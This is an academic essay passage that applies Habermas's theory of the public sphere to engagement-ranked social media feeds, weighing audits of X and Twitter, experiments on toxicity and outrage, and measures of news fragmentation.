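Gilbert (2018), in *Algorithmic culture and the colonization of life-worlds*, had already used Habermas's theory to connect two common complaints about algorithms, that they make communication private and that they give each person a separate stock of knowledge and experience. The father, the woman opposite the school and the retired teacher could make both complaints about their feeds. Gilbert aimed to give the complaints a theoretical form, not to test them.

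Platforms with ranked feeds, such as X, select the posts that reach each user. Habermas was therefore wrong about selection on these platforms when he wrote that platform companies "neither produce, nor edit nor select" what they carry. He himself says later in the essay that platforms steered by algorithms are far from neutral. The correction helps his argument about responsibility, because a company that chooses what people see is more responsible for it than one that only passes messages on.

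He wanted the law to make platforms liable for false content, much as it obliges broadcasters to correct false reports, and he thought competition law was the wrong tool. Liability would give platforms a reason to remove the stranger's post claiming that the parents only want free childcare. It might also give them a reason to remove a mother's truthful account of the breakfast club, if checking it cost more than deleting it. Liability would not change how platforms rank everything else, including accurate posts that contain no reasons.

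The essay's evidence is about which media people use. In Germany, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020, and among people aged 14 to 29 it fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent. But in a European Union survey at the end of 2019, 77 per cent of respondents named television as a main source of national political news, and only 20 per cent named social media. Habermas concluded that, for the time being, television and radio were giving at least three-quarters of the electorate reliable and varied political information. The retreat he feared involved a growing minority. He also acknowledged that there were no data to test his hypothesis about how people perceive the public sphere, and that researchers struggle to measure the quality of debate even in a parliamentary committee.

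### The argument in four steps

The case against engagement ranking that emerges from this tradition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People renew shared meanings by giving reasons and testing them.
2. An engagement score allots attention without regard to reasons.
3. People who want attention come to aim at the score.
4. Public talk therefore renews shared meanings less than it otherwise would.

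Someone could accept that scores ignore reasons and still doubt that the town has lost anything, so each step needs its own support.

### Do people need reasons to renew shared meanings?

Taylor's traveller made the heat a shared matter without giving a reason. People also renew what they have in common by singing together, telling jokes and running a summer fair. The photograph of children planting a hedge may do more for the town's feeling about its school than a dozen careful posts about the roof. Even Horkheimer and Adorno's circle disagreed about this, as Walter Benjamin placed his hopes in the popular art that Adorno opposed.

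The premise is therefore too strong if it means that only reasons can sustain shared meaning. A narrower and more plausible version is that people who disagree about what a shared phrase requires of them have to exchange reasons to revise it together. A photograph can remind the town that it values "the same start", but it can't settle whether a child in a wheelchair gets that start in a building whose best classrooms are upstairs.

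Part of this narrower claim is conceptual, because reaching an understanding about a disputed phrase involves answering objections to it. The empirical part is that communities that stop arguing lose the shared meaning over time. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing towns that settled such disputes by argument with towns that settled them by payments or a headcount. If people in both kinds of town could still explain the phrase to one another equally well ten years later, that would be evidence against the premise.

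Nancy Fraser objected to Habermas's assumption that people should do this work in one public. In 1990 she argued that a single arena favours those who already dominate it, and that excluded groups need arenas of their own, which she called subaltern counterpublics. Her main example was American feminism. Women used the movement's journals, bookshops and meetings to develop terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that had no public name. They then took these terms to the wider public, so a period of separate discussion gave the whole society more shared meaning.

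Feeds can help such groups to form. Suppose the school has told several parents of disabled children, separately, that the upstairs classrooms are a timetabling problem. A feed that tracks what they read might bring them together, and they might discover that they share a complaint and find a better name for it. Habermas's essay allows for this, since he says that movements which build counterpublics share the idea of a public that includes everyone and want to correct its narrow vision. The circles he fears, by contrast, reject dissenting voices. On this view, counting the groups that a platform's users have split into would not show whether anything was wrong. It would be more informative to check whether the parents' new phrase reaches the rest of the town and whether the town's objections reach the parents.

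Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist, rejects the emphasis on reasons. She sees politics as a struggle between camps held together by passion and loyalty, and argues that the ideal of rational consensus hides the fact that one side has won. In her view, a democracy can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to fight. She calls this agonism, from the Greek word for a contest. On this view, an angry thread about Mill Lane is not necessarily a cause for alarm.

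Habermas's later position is closer to Mouffe's than this contrast suggests. In his 2022 essay, he says that to argue is to contradict, and that people who believe they are right will argue more fiercely. He calls consensus in the public sphere unattainable, but he does require citizens to agree on the basic principles of their constitution and to regard political adversaries as opponents rather than enemies. He and Mouffe still disagree about what keeps the losers loyal. Habermas thinks they must be able to see the contest as one over the better reasons, whereas Mouffe thinks they need only recognise the other side as legitimate and be able to hope to win next time. If she is right, a feed could fill with unreasoned partisanship and do little harm as long as each side still accepted the other as legitimate. Researchers would then learn more from measuring hostility to opponents than from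 counting the reasons people give.

### Good arguments can be popular

The premise about attention follows almost directly from how the ranking is built, since X's published weights take no account of reasons. But ranking by engagement may still favour reasons by accident. The mother who explains that the breakfast club lets her work nights might get more likes than anyone else that week. People also share articles that changed their minds and reply to points that trouble them. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that ranking by engagement gives reasons less attention than some realistic alternative would.

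That can be tested empirically. Suppose that 1,000 recent posts are candidates for the woman's feed and 200 of them give a reason for or against something. A feed of 35 posts chosen at random would contain seven of these on average. If the ranked feed regularly contains two, the ranking disfavours posts that give reasons, and if it contains twelve, the ranking favours them, whatever its designers intended. Someone would have to read the posts and decide which ones give reasons, and a bad reason would count as much as a good one. Even so, a result of twelve across many users and topics would be strong evidence against the critics.

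The score also omits the user's own reasons. Fisher (2022), in *Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self*, argues that digital platforms produce knowledge about people without drawing on their self-reflection. He uses a different part of Habermas's work, a theory of knowledge that takes psychoanalysis as its model. A patient gains insight by working out why she acts as she does, and the insight gives her some freedom to act differently. A feed can record that the woman spent forty minutes on the Mill Lane arguments without her considering why. Surveys such as YouTube's are a partial exception, since a viewer has to think before giving a video two stars, but YouTube collects her rating without her explanation of it.

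### Broadcasters had scores too

Commercial television never allocated attention according to the quality of arguments. Figueiredo and Bolaño describe how broadcasters sold their audiences to advertisers. Survey firms questioned a sample of viewers to estimate who was watching at a given hour, and the price of an advertisement depended on the time slot and the kind of people watching. Schedulers therefore needed programmes that would attract a particular group, keep it from switching to rival channels and bring it back each week. A current affairs programme that lost its audience was at risk of being dropped, even if its guests argued well.

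If scores can displace reasons, they were doing so before feeds existed. Habermas accepts much of this, saying that researchers have observed politics drifting towards entertainment since the 1930s and that social media have intensified the drift. It is therefore fair to compare feeds with television that depended on ratings, rather than with a well-run town meeting.

Two differences might still matter. First, ratings were coarse, as a sample could show that an audience had shrunk by a tenth but not which sentence had bored the retired teacher. Second, users' tracked interactions now attract an audience for advertisers, as programmes once did, which Figueiredo and Bolaño see as the main change. These interactions, such as the woman's reply to her neighbour, also supply the data for choosing what each user sees next.

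The other difference is that editors could defy the ratings, and their profession sometimes expected them to. An editor could run a dull report on the council's budget because residents ought to know about it. No one at X makes that decision about a particular post in a particular feed. The contrast has weakened because newsrooms now follow similar numbers. Habermas cites work by the media researchers Otfried Jarren and Renate Fischer, who describe newsrooms turning from places of political debate into centres that coordinate the supply of content. If editors usually gave in to the ratings even before that, the loss of editors would explain little. To show that feeds made a difference, researchers would need to find that edited outlets under commercial pressure gave more space to reasons than engagement-ranked feeds do now.

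### Must speakers aim at the score?

In the strongest version of the third premise, people on platforms stop trying to reach an understanding and start calculating, as the head of finance did when she tested six versions of her sentence. Some people certainly do this, and Habermas remarks that platforms have long tempted politicians to seek direct personal influence over voters. But most residents who post about a school are not running a campaign, and none of them can see the score that X's system gives a post for each viewer, only likes and replies.

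The argument does not require users to pursue scores deliberately. A man who gets forty replies when he is rude and none when he is careful may become ruder without planning to. Or he may stay the same while a more careful user gets no response and stops posting. In both cases, the talk on the platform drifts towards what scores well.

Experiments and records of users' posts can help to show whether people adapt in this way. Not every adaptation would support the critics. If the head of finance learns to open with the cost of the roof instead of the history of the building, she has changed her style to win attention but still given her reason. The premise would fail if feedback changed only how people expressed their reasons, or if they kept posting much as before regardless of the response. In his reply to Horkheimer and Adorno, Habermas found audiences less pliable than the theory of the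 culture industry had assumed. His own followers may be making the same mistake about people who post.

### Is engagement a kind of money?

Several writers go further and describe platforms as a new form of colonisation. *The Third Wave of Systemic Colonization* counts the automated manipulation of interactions and the continuous extraction of data as part of this colonisation. If the description is exact, engagement should work roughly like money, as a medium that coordinates people without reasons.

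An engagement score resembles money in that it puts unlike things on a single scale. A price does this for a roof and a library, and an engagement score does it for a joke and an objection to the budget. But an engagement score cannot be saved as money can. A roofer can spend next year what he earns today, while a score applies to only one post and one viewer. Followers last longer. Fuchs reports that Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, had 108 million followers at the start of that month and 237 million in late March 2026. Fuchs treats the increase as an indication, though not as evidence, that the company may have changed its ranking in its owner's favour. Musk's growing part in politics could also account for some of it. Even a large following is an insecure store of value, because the company can decide how large an audience it brings.

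Engagement is also hard to exchange. The woman can't pay the roofer in likes, and an influencer can turn an audience into income only when an advertiser or the platform pays for it in ordinary money. Engagement also lacks the legal backing that money has. Habermas held that law has to anchor money and power in everyday life before they can steer anything. A court will enforce the roofer's invoice, but a resident whose post reaches nobody has no comparable claim to an audience. Users also had no claim to compensation when Facebook stopped counting the angry reactions they had collected.

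The most important difference is that a price lets buyer and seller skip the argument, whereas a ranked feed leaves the argument to its users and affects which arguments they come across. The father can still read a post about the playing field, doubt it and say so. In this respect engagement is closer to a good reputation than to a price, since a neighbour can use a like to show that she trusts the writer. But a reader can ask a newspaper to justify itself and can't ask this of a score. The score also combines the neighbour's like with reactions that mean something quite different.

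It seems more accurate to say that money steers the platforms and engagement is the measure, as ratings were for television. Fuchs reports that Habermas endorsed a manifesto for publicly funded internet platforms, which would not depend on advertising. A public owner would have less reason to reward whatever keeps people in the app. But if its engineers copied Twitter's 2023 weights, the sneer about free childcare would still rank above the hedge. Figueiredo and Bolaño propose instead that governments force companies to open their code. X has since published much of its code voluntarily, but not the data behind its predictions.

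### From the feed to the town

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not follow directly, because people also talk elsewhere. A resident who reads only insults in her feed may hear both sides at the school gate. Feeds also create talk that would not otherwise happen. Suppose that before the town had a platform, its residents made 100 public remarks about Mill Lane, in letters and at meetings, and half gave reasons. The platform adds 1,000 posts, a tenth of which give reasons. The number of remarks with reasons rises from 50 to 150, although their share falls from a half to less than one in seven.

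Which of these figures matters depends on how much people read. A resident with time for twenty remarks would once have come across about ten reasons, but if she now reads at random she will come across fewer than three. If the ranking shows her the reasoned posts, she may be better off than before. The critics' conclusion depends heavily on what the ranking selects and how much of a community's attention it directs.

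The argument also depends on whether ranking causes the public to fragment at all. The political theorist Simone Chambers argues that this fragmentation is a political problem, not a technological one. Habermas's own essay offers considerable support for her view. He attributes the storming of the United States Capitol in January 2021 partly to political elites who had disappointed many citizens' legitimate expectations for decades, and describes how rising inequality and deregulated markets weakened people's trust that voting could improve their lives. Someone who has concluded that the council never listens has little reason to follow its debates, whatever her feed contains.

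Habermas answers that deeper causes do not excuse us from looking for obvious ones. This is reasonable, since a grievance can begin in politics and still spread further because of a ranking. But his answer does not show how much the ranking adds. Comparing countries would help a little. If people in two countries use the same feeds and only one country's public has split into hostile camps, the feeds alone cannot have caused the split, though they might have made it worse. A more direct test is to change the ranking for randomly chosen people within one country. They would have the same parties, inequality and disappointments as everyone else, so if they came to argue differently, politics alone could not explain it.

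## What engagement ranking selects and what it teaches those who post

Before researchers change anyone's feed, they need to know what its ranking selects. They can find out without the platform's help by comparing two versions of one person's feed. Audits of Twitter, and later X, compared each user's ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the accounts the user followed. Angry posts from those accounts can appear in both feeds, so any extra anger in the ranked feed must come from which of those accounts' posts the ranking chose or from the posts by strangers that it added.

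### Twitter's two timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants read all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged which emotions the author expressed, said how it made them feel, and answered further questions if it was political.

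The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average in the chronological timeline.

| Participants' answers | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
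| Strength of partisan leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all posts | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about own political side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The ranking favoured anger most, especially in politics. Its effects on hostility and on readers' feelings about their opponents were smaller. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, with the ranked timeline. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company would keep whatever made people want to return.

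Participants might have read anger into an opponent's calm post, so the researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge the posts. Its judgments pointed in the same direction. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit recorded each person's feed at only one moment. The audit is still strong evidence about what the 2023 ranking selected, because it compared each person's ranked timeline with that same person's chronological timeline.

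Milli and colleagues did not ask whether posts gave reasons, so a ranking could have produced all of their results whether it gave reasoned posts more room, less room or the same amount. An angry post can also be well argued. The mother who depends on the breakfast club, for example, might write a post that is both the angriest and the best argued of the week.

### Ranking by what people say they want

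To test whether people enjoy conflict, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see posts like each one they had read. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but wanted the ranked political posts less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer. In politics, then, the ranking held people's attention with posts they were less likely to say they wanted, as the model of impulsive and considered choice would predict.

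The researchers then used the answers to build a third timeline. They gave a post 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring posts out of the twenty or so available. The posts in this timeline were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked one, and they expressed less hostility between political camps.

Almost all of the reduction in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's opponents. If the father at Mill Lane joined the campaign to keep the school, a feed built on his answers would remove the sneer about free childcare, but it might also remove the merger camp's best argument about teachers' pay and keep his own camp's insults.

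This result may be specific to political loyalty. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may regard favouring their own ethnic group as an impulse to resist, but favouring their own party as a considered opinion.

It might also be possible to reduce hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. One variant did this, and reduced hostility greatly, by ranking the less hostile of two equally wanted posts higher. The small pool of posts limits both results, since the engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other side that its users would be glad to read.

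*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* helps explain why a company might hesitate. In its experiment, when the system predicted what people actually wanted, they were more likely to choose its recommendations and enjoyed them more. When it predicted what they ideally wanted, they thought their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that judged the two systems by clicks would keep the first, though the second might be better for a company that charged a subscription.

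### Professed values and the pull of replies

People's wishes about single posts may change quickly, so Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about their more lasting values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen basic human values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature. An extension collected both of the user's feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed.

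The ranking favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It disfavoured posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

To compare these preferences with the users' own, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose the woman opposite the school puts caring first, nature second and tradition third, while the feed favours tradition, then caring, then nature. The positions differ by 1, 1 and 2. The formula subtracts from 1 six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of values:

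1 − (6 × 6)/(3 × 8) = −0.5

Across the nineteen values, people's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the ranking favoured. People had chosen accounts that roughly suited their values, but the ranking of those accounts' posts leaned slightly against them.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did over the next 24 hours. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary of the work, says that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is a broader claim than these figures support.

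Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these reactions, but the ranking formula could give them great influence. In Twitter's 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If the system's predictions matched the observed frequencies and every other reaction were a like, 1,000 reactions would include 68 replies, contributing 68 × 27 = 1,836 units, and 932 likes, contributing 932. Replies would then supply about two-thirds of the total. Under the August 2026 weights, in which a reply ordinarily counts ten times as much as a like, they would supply 42 per cent.

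From this, the researchers propose a loop. When a user replies to a post that offends her values, the system learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them. The people at Mill Lane who most want to defend the school against sneers would therefore see the most sneers.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The data on personal engagement contain 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, so a 6.8 per cent share is about 65 replies. The study was also observational. Nobody changed the reply weight or stopped some users from replying to see whether their feeds improved, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

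### Why the mismatch was larger for Democrats

Democrats' values had a correlation of −0.23 with what the ranking favoured, and Republicans' values had a correlation of −0.04. In their account for general readers, reprinted in Stuff, the researchers describe the feed as "more than four times" more misaligned for Democrats. That ratio is misleading because the Republican figure is so close to zero. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Together, the two rounds suggest a weak mismatch for Democrats and almost no relation for Republicans.

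The proposed loop could explain the gap, since Democrats replied to posts that fitted their values less well. But the gap could also arise without a loop if X favoured posts about tradition and order for everyone, whatever they had replied to, because Democrats tend to rank those values lower. Epstein told 404 Media that X might contain more right-wing content, or that Democrats and Republicans might react differently, but declined to speculate further (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

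Nikita Bier of X answered that the feed no longer favoured replies in this way, because the company had since boosted friends' posts. When he announced that change in July 2026, he said the missing data on mutual follows had made replies feel like a "battleground" full of strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that X had not said how it would measure success.

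Bier's answer does not contradict the study, whose data came from nearly two years before the change, but it does mean that the 2024 correlations may not describe X's feed today. His admission about angry replies and ragebait supports the part of the loop that the researchers could not test from outside. He did not explain the difference between the parties. Anyone could check his claim of a large improvement by repeating the audit with the same extension.

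Epstein and Bernstein, the study's senior author, do not want feeds simply to match people's values. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything agreed with a person's values would be a "scary and dark reality". *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Epstein and Bernstein developed with other colleagues to rank feeds by values that users choose. The method would give the woman at Mill Lane more control over her feed, but it would still order posts for her alone.

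### Does hostility keep people in the app?

An engagement ranking will favour hostility only if hostility produces engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does by hiding toxic posts from some users. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed an extension that recorded their activity for six weeks. For a random group, it also hid any post or comment that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

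On Facebook, the group shown less toxic content spent about 9 per cent less time a day and saw fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Some users moved part of their time to other sites, such as Reddit, so a platform that reduced toxic content on its own might lose some of its audience to a competitor.

People who spend less time in an app are not necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts later, and by that measure some of the toxic posts made people worse off. The retired teacher may open a thread out of curiosity even though she would have paid to avoid it.

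The extension removed posts after the platforms had chosen them, so the experiment did not test ranking directly. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a direct test with eight million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced its ranked feed with random posts for randomly chosen users. Their exposure to toxic content fell by 27 per cent, but their use of the platform fell by 35 per cent. Kalra found that these users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind.

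Exposure to hateful posts fell by less than use did, so the random feed may not have shown fewer of them per minute. Much of the benefit could have come from people spending less time on a duller app. A random feed also shows hateful posts to people whose personalised feed would have left them out. Kalra's results therefore do not support the claim that ranking adds hateful posts to every feed. Ranking also keeps people scrolling, so they see more posts of every kind.

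### What likes teach

Besides choosing among existing posts, ranking may also influence what people write next, because they notice how others respond to their posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software trained to recognise moral outrage to study 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for outraged posts tended to express more outrage afterwards.

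Both changes could have had a common cause, since a scandal can make people angry and make others like their angry posts. The researchers therefore also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in all, on a simulated platform where they controlled the feedback. Participants came to express more outrage when it earned more approval.

Psychologists call this reinforcement learning. In a simple version, a person has an estimate *V* of the response that a kind of post will get. After getting a response *r*, he changes the estimate to

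*V* + α(*r* − *V*)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly he learns. Suppose a man at Mill Lane expects five replies to a rude post and gets forty. If α is 0.1, his estimate rises to 8.5. After ten rude posts with forty replies each, it is about 28, and rudeness seems worth the trouble.

Brady and colleagues also found that people copied the habits of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users depended less on likes when deciding whether to express it. Changing the rewards may therefore not reduce outrage quickly where it is already the norm.

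This can happen without a ranking, since people can like an outraged post in a chronological feed too. But a ranking can increase the reward by showing a post to more people. If 2 per cent of readers reply to the man's rude post, he gets four replies from an audience of 200 and forty from an audience of 2,000. Brady and colleagues measured the effect of feedback, but not how much of that feedback was due to the ranking.

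Readers also learn from the feed. In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady argues that algorithms distort this learning, leading to misperception and conflict. According to the theory behind this view, as summarised by Milli and colleagues, people tend to pay attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and a ranking trained on attention shows them more of it. A newcomer to a town who learns from her feed how people there argue may conclude that most of them are hostile, even though most have posted nothing. She may then post in a hostile way herself or stay silent.

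Some people also study the ranking deliberately. Mick reads X's code releases with the help of the assistant Claude and draws lessons from them for people who post, including a warning about fishing for replies. If he has read the code correctly, this advice could improve some conversations. It also shows that at least a few users aim at the score, as the critical theorists assume.

### Does seeing less hostility make people less hostile?

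If people copy what they see, hiding hostile posts from them should make their own posts milder. In the toxicity experiment, participants who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts on average, even though the extension did not alter what they wrote. If this effect is general, the effects of a single change to a feed could spread from reader to reader.

Two much larger trials give reason for caution. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports experiments with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The second trial, in 2023 and 2024, used software to score posts and comments as people created them and filtered offensive ones from the newsfeed. Filtering did not change how much people took part, how much offensive content they wrote or how often they visited.

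The Nextdoor trials were far larger than the browser extension experiment, which had 742 participants, and they tested a filter that a platform could use. They should therefore count for more on whether filtering makes neighbours politer. But the two findings can both be true. The extension had a low threshold and worked across three platforms, so it may have removed more of the hostility that people saw. Neighbours also know that they may meet in person, which could restrain them whatever the feed contains. It is therefore plausible that toxicity is contagious, but this may not hold on every platform or for every filter.

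### How ranking reaches people with unranked feeds

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026), a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that most debate about feeds focuses on readers and overlooks the supply of posts. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. This could happen even if a few months of using a ranked feed didn't change any reader's opinions.

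For example, ranking still affects what the retired teacher sees, even though she uses only a chronological feed and thinks she has escaped it. She follows the man whose rude posts drew forty replies, and the reward he got from readers using ranked feeds has changed what he writes. Her friends also repost things from their own ranked feeds.

The ranking can even affect whom a user follows. If she used the ranked feed for a year before switching to the chronological one, some of the accounts she now sees are ones she discovered through the ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that people on X who switched off the ranked feed kept following accounts they had discovered through it.

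Ranking's effect on what people post is easy to miss in an experiment. Suppose that before the platform introduced ranking, 20 of every 100 posts about Mill Lane were hostile. Ranking rewards hostility, and after a year 40 of every 100 are hostile. A chronological feed now shows 40 per cent hostile posts, and the ranked feed, which favours them, shows 60 per cent. A researcher who randomly assigns residents to the two feeds will find a difference of 20 percentage points. But ranking has raised the hostile share by 40 points in the ranked feed and by 20 in the chronological one, and no resident still has the original feed for comparison.

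The same difficulty affects audits. Milli and colleagues note that their chronological timelines may already have contained posts written to suit the ranking, in which case the ranking's full effect on anger would be larger than 0.47 standard deviations. To detect the effect on what people write, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities. It could, for instance, give everyone in one set of towns a chronological feed for a year and compare their posts with those from similar towns. The separation would be imperfect because people in different towns interact online, but most talk about a village school probably stays local.

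Clementson's commentary makes an argument but does not estimate how much the supply of posts has changed. Experiments by Brady and colleagues support the claim that rewards influence what people post, and the Nextdoor trials suggest that removing hostile posts afterwards may not reverse that influence. The size of the whole effect remains unknown.

### Trouble without engagement ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, give a reason to doubt that ranking is the main cause of social media's problems. They built a small platform whose users were language models, each with a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. The simulated users could post, repost and follow one another, but no system learned what would engage each of them. The platform still developed familiar problems: users gathered among the like-minded, a few accounts got most of the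 attention, and more partisan users became more prominent.

Larooij and Törnberg trace these problems to how reactions shape the network. A simulated user reposts something that provokes it, and the repost brings the author new readers. Some of them become followers, so the author's next post starts with a bigger audience. The researchers tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, and got modest improvements at best. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent.

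The simulation shows that reposting and following, at least among these simulated users, are enough to produce the three patterns. It can't show that they produce the same patterns on X, where ranking also operates, or how much each cause contributes. Very different mechanisms can also produce these patterns, so the resemblance to real platforms is only weak evidence that the simulation works as they do.

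The simulated users are a further difficulty. Their training text probably includes posts that people wrote on ranked platforms. If those people had learned to be provocative because ranking rewarded it, the models may reproduce the habit on a platform that never rewarded it. Models may also exaggerate when they play a partisan. Researchers could test this by checking whether the simulated users repost the same messages as the survey respondents whose profiles they were given.

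Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter found more anger in people's ranked timelines than in chronological timelines collected at the same time. Even a perfect simulation would not undermine that finding, because the fact that an unranked platform can also go wrong does not explain the difference. The simulation does cast doubt on the hope that a chronological feed would be calm. If the man at Mill Lane can build a following from reposts alone, he still has a reason to be rude after the ranking is removed.

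## Whether people still share topics and the meanings of words

Researchers have to measure shared exposure to topics separately from tone. A feed can make a town's argument angrier while everyone still follows the same argument, and a civil feed can leave residents with no common topic to discuss. Researchers also have to allow for the possibility that people read the same stories but no longer use the words in them the same way.

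### Four readers and four stories

Suppose four residents each read two stories a day from a supply of four: the school closure (a), the bill for the roof (b), a plan to widen the bypass (c) and shorter library hours (d). On Monday all four read a and b. On Tuesday one reads a and b, another c and d, another a and c, and the last b and d. Count the overlap between two people as the number of stories they share, divided by two. On Monday every pair scores 1, so the average is 1. Tuesday has six pairs, of which four share one story and two share none:

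(4 × ½ + 2 × 0)/6 = 1/3

On Tuesday each person still reads two stories, but the town as a whole reads four instead of two. Someone who checked the variety of each feed separately would miss the change, because it shows up only when the feeds are compared.

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed fragmentation, a measure of how much news recommendations differ between users. It compares the ranked lists of stories recommended to each pair of users, subtracts their overlap from 1 and averages the results. A score of 0 means that all users get the same list, and 1 means that no two users have a story in common.

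Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced the overlap with a distance between probability distributions. They turn each user's list into a distribution over stories, in which an item at rank *r* has weight 1/*r*, and scale the weights to add up to 1. In a list of two stories, the upper one therefore counts for two-thirds and the lower one for a third. For two users with distributions P and Q, they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

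J(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) measures how widely a distribution is spread. Fragmentation is the square root of J, averaged over pairs of users.

Without rank weights, each of a resident's two stories counts for half. Two residents who share one story on Tuesday have J = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the distance between them, the square root of J, is 0.71. Two who share nothing are at a distance of 1. The average distance is 0.80 on Tuesday and 0 on Monday. With rank weights, two people who get the same two stories in opposite order are 0.29 apart, which is reasonable if many readers stop after the top headline.

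### Measuring real news lists

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measure on records of what MSN News showed its users over six weeks in the autumn of 2019. Four recommenders trained to predict clicks scored between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.89 for an ordering by popularity and 0.94 for a random ordering.

The researchers only reordered the articles that MSN had already shown each user, seldom more than twenty, and those lists must have differed a good deal to begin with. This helps explain the odd result for popularity, since the most popular articles ought to be much the same for everybody. Many of the articles also had one recorded click or none, so ordering them by popularity often came down to chance. By these scores, the trained recommenders fragmented readers slightly less than chance would have. The scores don't measure how much more fragmented MSN's readers already were than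 people who all read the same front page.

The measure also depends on software correctly grouping articles about the same story. In *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations*, Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on 1,394 articles that people had sorted into ten large stories, such as a dam disaster in Brazil. The most successful method used a language model to represent the meaning of each article, then merged the most similar articles step by step. It did substantially better than matching articles by their words, the method Vrijenhoek and colleagues had used. Even so, Polimeno and colleagues found low fragmentation hard to detect. When software treats two reports of one event as separate stories, readers who both know about the event seem to share nothing, so the MSN scores may be too high.

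Researchers also have to decide how broad a story is. Polimeno and colleagues used large events because a person who has never heard of one clearly lacks knowledge that others have, while the consequences of missing a smaller episode within it are harder to identify. By that standard, the father who read posts about the drive and the woman who read posts about the playing field share a story, since both were reading about Mill Lane. If the researcher divides the news more finely, the two share none. The finer division better reflects the town's problem, because neither knew what the other objected to, but it would also separate people who had merely read different reports of the same council meeting.

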